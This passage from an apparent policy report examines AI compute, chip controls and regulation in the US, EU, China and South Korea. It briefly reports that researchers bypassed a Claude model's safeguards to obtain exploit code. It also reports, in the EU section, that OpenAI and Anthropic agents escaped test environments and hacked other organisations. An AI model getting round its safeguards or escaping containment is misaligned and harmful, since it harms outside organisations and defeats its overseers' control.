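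The distinction matters for judging the chip controls because American labs can restrict access to their own models whatever the export rules are, and a compute advantage that rivals can partly offset by copying gives a smaller lead than the number of chips suggests. At current growth rates, halving a thirteen-month lead would still leave American labs about six months ahead. A much larger buildout would add little to that, since doubling the American compute advantage from sixteen to thirty-two times would add about three months before any distillation.

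### Who uses Chinese models

The American lead is smaller in the use of open-weight models, and in some respects China is ahead. By March 2026 Alibaba's Qwen was the largest family of models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, with more than 100,000 versions adapted by other developers. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes a cycle in which wide use leads to improvements that attract more users. Low prices also encourage use. CAISI found V4-Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the most comparable American model, on five of seven benchmarks.

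Publishing weights also gets around a shortage of chips. When an American company downloads K3 and runs it in its own data centre, Moonshot needs no compute to serve that customer. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, thinks Beijing tolerates the release of such strong models mostly because officials underestimate AI's risks, but partly because of this shortage. If he is right about the shortage, the export controls have encouraged Chinese labs to spread their models abroad.

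The OpenRouter rankings usually cited as evidence of Chinese dominance are somewhat misleading, according to Epoch AI. Chinese models often lead them, but OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to many models, and most people who use Claude don't go through it. American companies have a large lead in revenue and users. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, and ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice that many a week.

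Downloads matter more if Jeffrey Ding is right that nations gain most from spreading a technology through their economies. But when an American manufacturer runs Qwen on its own servers, it adds to American productivity, and Alibaba may earn nothing. China does gain influence over which tools developers learn and build on, though that influence is harder to value.

China's position could also change quickly. K3 costs an average of $0.94 per task, only about a tenth less than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the price advantage shrinks as Chinese models get bigger. Alibaba has kept the largest version of Qwen 4 closed. In November the American company Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini, a small open-weight model that scores 20 on Artificial Analysis's index, the same as Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B, which came out several months earlier.

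## American rules at home: the 2023 reporting order, its repeal and what followed

American labs have stayed several months ahead of Chinese ones while the rules at home changed repeatedly. The federal government required developers to report their largest training runs from October 2023 until it dropped the requirement in January 2025. California began regulating the same companies in January 2026. That June, the Commerce Department's use of an export power led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models for 18 days. These changes offer some evidence on whether domestic rules slow American AI development.

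### What Executive Order 14110 required

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Its reporting duties rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sorts companies' duties into four groups: notifying the government of a frontier training run, describing how they protected it from hackers and thieves, reporting large data centres and large computing jobs for foreign customers, and sharing the results of safety tests.

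The order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences. It also covered any cluster in one data centre with a theoretical speed above 10^20 operations per second. A company could install 50,000 H100s in one data centre before it had to report the cluster, or 100,000 if their speed is rated on 16-bit instead of 8-bit numbers. At full speed, a cluster that size would take 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days, to reach the model threshold. Real runs reach perhaps a third of full speed, so it would take about five weeks.

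The order capped nothing. It gave officials no power to hold up a training run or limit a company's chips.

In September 2024 BIS proposed making the reports quarterly, with each one covering a company's plans for the next six months. It expected no more than 15 companies to pass the thresholds and estimated their combined paperwork at 5,000 hours a year, about the work of two or three full-time employees. BIS never finalized the rule. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

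Belfield had suggested going much further. He wrote that regulators could, over time, require a risk assessment before each frontier run, then approve or refuse the run, and let only companies that accepted oversight accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. That last step would have been a full domestic GPU restriction. He expected compliance to cost a small fraction of what the models cost, because only a few companies make frontier runs, and only once or twice a year. But his estimate covered reports and assessments, and a lab would lose far more money than it spent on paperwork if a regulator took months to approve a run.

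### The repeal as a test

If the reporting order had held American companies back, growth should have slowed while it applied and picked up afterwards. The public figures don't show that pattern:

| Measure | Before the order | While it applied | After the repeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest publicly estimated training run (FLOP) | 2×10^25 (GPT-4, March 2023) | 5×10^25 (Gemini Ultra, December 2023) | 5×10^26 (Grok 4, July 2025) |
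| Nvidia's worldwide data-centre revenue compared with a year earlier | 3.2 times (year to January 2024, partly under the order) | 2.4 times (year to January 2025) | 1.65 times (nine months to October 2025) |
| American share of new AI compute | 60–63% (2022 and 2023) | 60–63% (2024) | 72% (2025), 78% (first half of 2026) |

Training compute for the largest models grew at nearly the same rate before and after the order. GPT-4 used about 70 times as much as GPT-3, which came out 33 months earlier, so compute grew about 4.6-fold a year before the order. Grok 4 came out 28 months after GPT-4 and used about 25 times as much, which is fourfold growth a year, and the order applied for about half of that time. The table shows a jump at Grok 4 because it compares a December 2023 model with one from July 2025. After the repeal, some labs even used less compute for a new model. For example, Epoch AI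 thinks that OpenAI used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which it had released six months earlier.

Nvidia's sales grew faster under the order than after its repeal, so they don't show that the repeal helped. They don't show that the reporting duties raised sales either, because growth slows when a company already sells over $100 billion of chips a year and its suppliers can't expand any faster. The American share of the world's compute rose after the repeal, but in the same months Washington blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and Beijing then told Chinese companies not to buy it, so the drop in China's purchases explains some of the rise.

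OpenAI released two major models in the 15 months before the order, three while it applied and at least five in the 15 months after its repeal. Labs now release smaller updates more often, so the count exaggerates the change. Epoch AI's capability index is a better measure of progress, and its growth rate nearly doubled from April 2024, nine months before the repeal.

The most direct evidence comes from xAI, which finished pre-training Grok 3 in early January 2025, while the order still applied. Grok 3 was probably the first publicly known model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the order's reporting threshold, and it used several times that many. A developer that found the reporting duty burdensome could have stopped just short of the threshold.

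A comparison of this kind can rule out a large effect, such as a reporting duty that halved the growth of training runs, but it can't detect a small one. Suppose the order had reduced American labs' compute by 5%. At the current 13-fold yearly growth in effective compute, the delay would be 12 × ln(1/0.95) / ln(13), or about a quarter of a month. A one-week delay couldn't be distinguished from the effects of other changes between 2023 and 2025, when investors were putting large sums into AI and Nvidia moved to a new generation of chips. There is also no way to observe what would have happened if the order had stayed in force.

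The order's duty to send the government reports was so light that its repeal provides little evidence about the effects of stricter rules. Such a duty is a poor test of Vice President Vance's warning, made in Paris in February 2025, that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry".

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues instead that regulation often helps. He points out that companies report smoother development when they have well-designed governance frameworks, and that unclear liability can paralyse them. But much of the research he relies on concerns environmental rules. One review he cites found that such rules usually have small effects on competitiveness. That is some reassurance, though an AI lab can lose customers because a rival released its product a month earlier, which isn't a risk for a factory installing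 a filter.

### The state laws

After the repeal, the states most interested in frontier AI passed their own laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. Brookings calls it the first enforceable American framework for the most advanced AI systems.

SB 53 keeps the federal order's threshold of 10^26 operations. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), it imposes further duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Steptoe, another law firm, adds that the revenue test counts a developer's affiliates, potentially including major investors, so a young lab with a wealthy investor may qualify. Developers above the revenue threshold must publish a written framework for managing catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines this roughly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute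 to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation.

To meet opponents' objections to SB 53, legislators dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definitions, according to a California Assembly analysis. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier. The result is a disclosure law, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes its duties that way. A developer can train any model on any number of chips as long as it publishes its plans and follows them.

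Some capable models also fall below the threshold. DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro with about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the California limit, so the law probably does not cover the model even though Californians can use it.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The legislature's first version would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The signed act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

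Federal politicians have tried repeatedly to stop state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. Its supporters said that without it the United States would lose the AI race to China. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration then threatened action against states with burdensome AI rules, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such rules in court. Congress has still not overridden the state laws.

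No one seems to have published a measurement of what either law costs developers. The estimate of 5,000 hours for the federal reports is a forecast for a rule that never took effect. SB 53 probably adds little cost for the largest labs, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before California required them.

### The June 2026 licence letter

The federal government made its most forceful intervention in frontier AI under a president who had promised not to interfere. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners, who used it to defend computer systems. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national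 anywhere in the world. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), he threatened criminal and civil penalties.

The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. They had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald (2026).

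Anthropic disputed the danger. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and wanted its product back on sale. Still, if the results are right, the letter denied foreigners abilities they could already get from a Chinese lab.

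The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department regularly sends such letters to chip companies about named Chinese customers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains, and often follows them with public rules, but a letter covering every foreign national had no precedent.

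An export rule could apply to conduct in California because American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States lost the right to use the models they had helped to build. The letter also covered "in-country transfers", which in the export rules means a change of user or use within a foreign country, so a customer in London could not have passed its access on to another firm there.

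The letter's export control did not prohibit Americans from using the models, but it took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

It is doubtful that the department had the power to do this. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two claimed grounds. The Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a separate regulation lets BIS require licences when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The firm notes that the department had never before treated an AI model, as distinct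 from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The letter also contradicted BIS's advice, in opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote access is not an export. The November rule on rented chips has a stronger legal basis because it regulates shipments.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter. On June 18 the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published a letter asking Lutnick about the consequences for other American AI companies. S&P Global (2026) reported that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, later told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to.

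The government restored access in stages. On June 26 it let Anthropic's foreign staff and a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained blocked. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Mythos 5 came back only for a set of American organisations, and Anthropic kept negotiating with the government over access for its other partners, even though no licence was now required.

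The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). OpenAI agreed without a formal order.

### What the letter did to Anthropic's business

The direct loss of sales is hard to find in Anthropic's accounts. According to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*, the company's revenue in the quarter that included the suspension was $11.6 billion, up from $787 million a year earlier, and it made its first operating profit. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when it was suspended, and customers could still use Anthropic's other models.

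Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% to 47% in the next quarter, and it made an operating loss. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed the loss on expensive short-term computing contracts and a charge for donations. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the slower growth to models that customers liked less than OpenAI's and to Fable's data rules, under which Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. Neither explanation involves the letter, though the interrupted launch probably didn't help.

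The forecasting company FutureSearch estimated how the controls affected Anthropic's plans to list on the stock market. Its central forecast for the listing date moved only from December 20 to December 15, 2026. But its estimate of the chance of a listing by May 21, 2027 fell from about 88% to 78%, because the government might have kept the controls in place. Most of that risk disappeared when Lutnick lifted them, and Anthropic set its share sale for November 19.

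Other consequences have lasted longer. To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new safety filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. It promised officials earlier access to its strongest models and significant computing power for government testing. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), the company told investors in its prospectus that similar orders could follow and could cause "significant reputational harm". *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the settlement as a fragile truce.

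Foreign customers also learned that the US government can cut off their access to American models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or any remedy under their contracts. It advises smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access and to keep open-weight models as a backup. Chinese labs make many of the strongest open-weight models, so following this advice could move customers from American companies to Chinese ones. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) made a similar prediction in June. There is no sign of a large shift so far. By autumn, nearly 12,000 organisations were each spending at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, more than ten times as many as a year before.

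Eighteen days is less than a tenth of the American lead over Chinese models, so one such episode doesn't threaten that lead, but a standing practice might. Anthropic argued that if the government withdrew every model with a narrow flaw in its safeguards, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company favours a law that would let officials block unsafe releases through a clear process. Just Security argues that a government unwilling to write general safety rules may have no tool except private letters to individual companies. Light regulation at home therefore didn't give Anthropic predictable conditions. A stricter rule known in advance might have harmed it less than a sudden order from an official who gave no public explanation.

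### Which GPU restrictions the United States lacks

None of these rules limits how many AI chips an American company may own. The position in early December 2026 is:

| Possible restriction | Does it apply in the United States? |
|---|---|
| Licence to buy, install or run AI chips | No |
| Cap on a company's chips or the size of a cluster | No |
| Cap on training compute, or approval before a training run | No |
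| Federal duty to report large clusters or training runs | No, not since January 2025 |
| Duty on cloud companies to check who rents chips in American data centres | No; BIS proposed one for foreign customers in January 2024 but didn't finish it |
| Ban on chips from particular makers | In part; BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere may break export rules |
| Duty to publish safety plans and report incidents | Yes, for large developers in California, and in New York from January 2027 |
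| Licence to give foreigners access to a model | Not at present; Commerce imposed one on Anthropic from June 12 to June 30, 2026 |

The warning about Huawei is the closest thing to a domestic chip ban, but it barely affects American companies because they can buy better chips from Nvidia.

The June letter wouldn't easily support limits on domestic compute. When Nvidia sells chips to Microsoft for a data centre in Virginia, nothing leaves the country and no foreign national receives controlled technology, so export law doesn't obviously apply. A cap on American compute would almost certainly need a new law, and some proposals now before Congress would move toward such a cap. Towns and counties can block a new data centre, but they can't control how many chips a company puts in an existing one.

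## The European Union's AI Act: regulation and a shortage of computing power

The European Union (EU) regulates AI developers more heavily than the US federal government or any American state does. Since August 2, 2026, its executive, the European Commission, has been able to make a developer change a model or take it off the European market. Europe has only about 5% of the world's AI compute, and opponents of AI regulation in the United States often blame the rules for that shortage.

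### What the AI Act requires

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The law covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A model counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, as the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* explains. Developers of such models must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

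The Act imposes heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model with deliberate attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from hackers. It can argue that its model is safe despite exceeding the threshold. Under *Article 51*, the Commission can also designate a smaller model with equivalent capabilities.

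The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a tenth of California's. At the cost per operation that DeepSeek reported for pre-training V3, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $16 million in chip rental and one of 10^26 about $160 million, so the European rules reach much smaller companies. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. Bertuzzi (2025) had reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany were pushing for a higher one to spare their own companies. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law and says it is reviewing the number, but the amendments of July 2026 left it at 10^25.

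The European Commission says its AI Office, which enforces these duties, starts with technical discussions. If those fail, it can demand information, examine the model, order the developer to reduce risks, and restrict or recall the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A developer with revenue of $11.6 billion every quarter, the amount Anthropic earned in the second quarter, could be fined up to about $1.4 billion.

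The first test involves the OpenAI and Anthropic agents that escaped their test environments last summer and hacked other organisations. By December 4 the Commission had sent the two companies only requests for information, though it was planning formal investigations, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The Act exempts research, and lawyers dispute whether it covers these incidents, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. If it doesn't, the Commission may have little power over models that a lab is still testing.

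The Act doesn't limit how many chips a company owns. Nobody needs the Commission's permission to build a cluster or start a training run. A developer that uses more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model takes on more duties but can keep training.

### How much compute Europe has

In the RAND report *Pooling Europe's compute*, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) estimate that Europe had an operating capacity of about 123,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) at the start of 2026, against roughly 1.4 million in the United States. Both numbers are far below what Epoch AI's chip counts imply, probably because RAND counted only data centres it could identify, so the ratio of eleven to one is more useful than the totals. Counting all confirmed and likely projects, they expect Europe to have 3.2 million H100e by 2030 and the United States at least 19.4 million, a ratio of about six to one.

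Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project on the continent's future in AI, estimates Europe's share of world compute at roughly 5%, down from 6–7% in early 2025. It projects about 2 gigawatts of European AI data centres by the end of 2026 and almost 21 by 2031. Europe's share would rise to 8% in 2028 and then fall. The forecast includes announced projects that companies may never build and omits some that they haven't announced.

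Europe's compute is also scattered. The EU has a network of 19 public "AI Factories", each with the computing power of up to 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to *Built for Purpose?* (Sieker, 2025). The largest public machine, JUPITER in Jülich, Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly comparable to an H100. Colossus 2 in Memphis has the computing power of 1.1 million H100s. The economics newsletter Silicon Continent argues that Europe's share of compute would be enough to work near the frontier if it were concentrated in a few places. It found that France is the only European country with a planned site among the world's twenty largest.

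France's Mistral, Europe's leading model developer, used to rely mostly on American cloud companies. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million for a data centre near Paris with 13,800 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, as The Decoder's *Mistral AI borrows 830 million dollars to operate a new data center* reported. At their rated speed these equal about 35,000 H100s. If they run at a third of that speed in practice, Mistral could pass the EU's 10^25 threshold for the Act's heavier duties in about ten days, but a run the size of xAI's Grok 4 would take well over a year, which puts it out of reach at this site.

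Mistral wants 200 megawatts of computing capacity by the end of 2027. With the same equipment throughout, that would be about 160,000 H100 equivalents, a level OpenAI passed sometime in 2024. Mistral also plans a larger expansion, and in August it sold companies including ASML multi-year shares of one gigawatt of capacity that it has not yet built (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*).

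### The delayed gigafactories

The Commission's main remedy is subsidised "AI gigafactories", which it announced in February 2025. An informal call drew 77 proposals. In July 2026 the Commission opened bidding for up to seven sites, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion of private investment, and 18 member states agreed to buy computing time jointly, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*.

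No bids had arrived by October, when the organisers moved the deadline for the large sites from November 12 to December 3, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports that they have since moved it again, to December 30. Bidders for medium-sized sites have until February 2027. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, called the November postponement "very regrettable" and said member states had asked for time to arrange finance and contracts, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026).

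The gigafactories would be modest by American standards. According to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*, up to four sites in the second phase would need three times as many chips as Europe's most powerful AI Factory, and up to three would need at least four times as many. Based on JUPITER's chip count, all seven together would hold about 580,000 chips. Woodward and Rogoyski put Colossus 2 alone at about 550,000.

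Bidders complain mainly about money and customers. Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* reports that they doubt many European companies want to rent chips to train their own models. Only €1 billion of the EU's promised €5 billion is available, and the rest depends on a 2028–2034 budget that politicians haven't agreed on. Bidders also object to a subsidy condition that splits capacity equally between training and running models, when demand is closer to 30% and 70%. The AI Act isn't among the complaints. Deutsche Telekom is still wary of the economics, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*.

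### Does regulation explain the gap?

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, made the best-known case against Europe's rules in *The Future of European Competitiveness*, a 2024 report for the Commission. He counted about 100 EU laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He criticised the AI Act's compute threshold in particular, because some leading models had already passed it. He mainly argued that compliance costs fall hardest on small companies, while the large ones that can afford them are often American. He didn't blame rules alone, and also called for a more unified market and up to €800 billion of extra investment a year.

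In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, attributes the gap less to regulation than to four other causes. European start-ups face many languages and national laws, so they grow more slowly than American ones, which have a single home market. Europe's capital markets are small and divided, so start-ups depend on banks, which are reluctant to lend to companies without assets. Harsh bankruptcy laws can leave failed founders in debt for years. The United States also attracts more of the world's technical talent, including Europeans.

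The timing mostly supports Bradford. Amazon launched its cloud business in 2006, twelve years before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. None of the five companies that owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 is European. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, when Europe was already far behind. The timing doesn't rule out some effect from the Act, since the Commission proposed it in 2021 and investors may have reacted before its duties began.

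A stronger argument is that an American lab selling a model in Paris has the same duties whether it trained the model in France or in Virginia, so the Act gives nobody a reason to put chips outside Europe. Leaving the EU doesn't seem to help either. Europe 2031 projects that France, where the Act applies in full, will have 37% of European AI compute by 2031. Britain, which has no equivalent law, isn't among the top three.

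Mistral trails its rivals more clearly in capital. It raised €3 billion in September 2026, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026), while Anthropic had raised $65 billion in a single round in May. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele also name lack of capital as the main cause of Europe's lag. Abiri's claim that investment flows towards regulated markets goes too far, given that private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025.

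The availability of electricity matters more than its price. European industrial users pay roughly twice as much as American ones. At Colossus 2's power use and an assumed American price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, doubling the price adds about $600 a year per H100e, compared with $32,000 for the building and equipment. Over five years, that raises the total cost by less than a tenth. The RAND researchers put more weight on slow grid connections and the lack of sites with enough power.

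### Delayed products and measured effects

European rules have clearly delayed AI products, as the companies' own announcements show:

| Product | First wide release | Release in the EU | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 (US and Britain) | July 2023 | Privacy regulators' questions |
| Meta AI assistant | April 2024 | March 2025 | Privacy regulators' objections to training on users' posts |
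| Llama 3.2 vision models | September 2024 | Licence excluded EU companies and residents | Meta cited unpredictable regulation |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | Around April 2025 | Apple cited the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition rules for large platforms |

All four came out before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began, and the disputes were mostly about privacy and competition law. Europeans lost months of use, which matters if adoption drives growth, as Jeffrey Ding argues. But the disputes held back American products, which if anything should have helped Mistral, so they don't explain why Europe has so few labs of its own.

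Economists have measured the GDPR's effects more carefully. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared after the law took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half. The study had no comparison group of apps that the law didn't affect, so some of that fall could have other causes.

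The closest evidence on computing power comes from *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández, Li and colleagues, 2024), which compares European and American customers of a large cloud company before and after the GDPR. Within two years, the European firms were storing 26% less data and doing 15% less computing than similar American firms. If the same 15% reduction applied to AI, removing it would raise Europe's computing power from 123,000 H100 equivalents to about 145,000 and cut the American lead from 11:1 to about 10:1.

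Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, studied French labour rules that start at 50 employees. Firms just below the limit innovated less, apparently because growing would bring them under the rules, and the economists estimate that the rules lower innovation in France by about 5%. A compute threshold could similarly tempt a developer to stay small, but an effect of 5%, or even 15%, is much smaller than an elevenfold gap.

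### Rules in China and South Korea

Unlike the EU, China checks AI services before the public can use them. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, a company offering generative AI to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration if the service could influence public opinion. To prepare, the company follows a technical standard and draws up at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including threats to "socialist core values". The model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 questions and refuse at least 95% of a separate set of forbidden questions.

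The review can be slow. Baidu unveiled its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the public only at the end of August, a longer wait than Bard's in the EU. By the end of 2024 the authorities had registered 302 services. Chinese labs trail American ones by only about four to eight months, even though they also face the export controls and Beijing's limits on foreign chips.

So labs can stay near the frontier under a pre-release review, although Chinese labs might be closer without it. The measures exempt research and services that the Chinese public can't use, so a lab can train a model and sell access abroad while it waits for the review. They regulate a model's output to users but don't limit training compute.

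South Korea also has a compute threshold. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP to assess and reduce risks and to monitor for safety incidents. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government has promised to impose no fines for at least the first year. The law hasn't deterred chip suppliers. In October 2025, ten months after parliament passed it, Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 GPUs to the South Korean government and four companies. That is more GPUs than RAND counted in operation in all of Europe.

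## Data centres: electricity, permits and local bans in the United States and China

American companies may buy as many GPUs as they like, but they can't run them without a building, electricity, cooling, and permits from state and local officials.

### From chips to megawatts

A site has to supply far more power than its GPUs use. Each server also contains ordinary processors and networking equipment, and the building needs switches, cooling and lighting. For data centres with Nvidia's Blackwell servers, Epoch AI estimates the total by multiplying three ratios:

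facility power = GPU power × 1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 = GPU power × 2.44

A data centre needs about 2.9 kilowatts for each Blackwell GPU rated at 1,200 watts, because it must also power the rest of the server, other computing equipment and cooling, and cover electrical losses.

Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, draws more power per chip, and Nvidia and the server maker Supermicro publish different figures for a whole site. Nvidia fits 40,000 Rubin GPUs into 100 megawatts in sites it designs itself, or 2.5 kilowatts per GPU. Supermicro, in *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, allows 5 megawatts for every 1,152 GPUs, or about 4.3 kilowatts per GPU, probably with a margin for peak demand.

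| Chip and basis | Power per GPU, whole site | 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell, Epoch AI's ratios | 2.9 kW | 290 MW |
| Rubin, Nvidia's site design | 2.5 kW | 250 MW |
| Rubin, Supermicro's allowance | 4.3 kW | 430 MW |

A cluster of 100,000 Rubins would use as much electricity as 190,000 to 330,000 homes. It would cost roughly $7.5 billion to $13 billion at the $30 billion per gigawatt given in Epoch AI's *Methodology*. On 8-bit numbers each Rubin is as fast as about nine H100s, so the cluster would have about four-fifths of Colossus 2's computing power and use less than half as much electricity. Companies that can buy the newest chips therefore need less electricity for the same work.

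*Election Aftershocks* (Nieboer, 2026) estimates that a one-year delay in getting power after the hardware arrives costs $8.4 million to $14.7 million per megawatt of computing equipment. For 100,000 Rubins, using Supermicro's figures, that would be $3 billion to $5 billion.

### The American build-out in 2026

In July, the five American hyperscalers were on course to spend more than $600 billion on infrastructure in 2026, 36% more than the year before, according to a projection in Getlen (2026), *New York’s Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses*. By October, four of them, excluding Oracle, planned to spend a combined total of as much as $740 billion, based on figures reported by Fortune. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts investment in AI data centres and their equipment at 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter, double its earlier share. The five companies' capital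 spending was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, so they increasingly have to borrow. Epoch AI still thinks financing is unlikely to be the first thing to stop the growth.

The United States had 62.7 gigawatts of data centres operating shortly before the November elections, including those that do no AI work, according to Cleanview's *Voters Will Soon Decide the Fate of America’s Trillion Dollar AI Buildout* (2026). Cleanview, which tracks individual projects, counts another 56.7 gigawatts under construction. Dabbs's *The election's data center glitch* reports that the data firm Aterio counts 86 gigawatts under construction, of which 22.5 are three-quarters complete. The property firm Cushman & Wakefield found that capacity under construction grew by 48% between December and June, according to The National's *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom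 under pressure* (2026).

The energy consultancy Rystad, in *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026), expects 121 of the 300 gigawatts of data-centre capacity planned for 2027–2030 to open in those years. It expects about two-thirds of the capacity planned for 2027–28 to open, but only a quarter of the capacity planned for 2029–30. Slow construction is already pushing nearly a third of the expected 2027–28 capacity past its planned year.

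### Waiting for power

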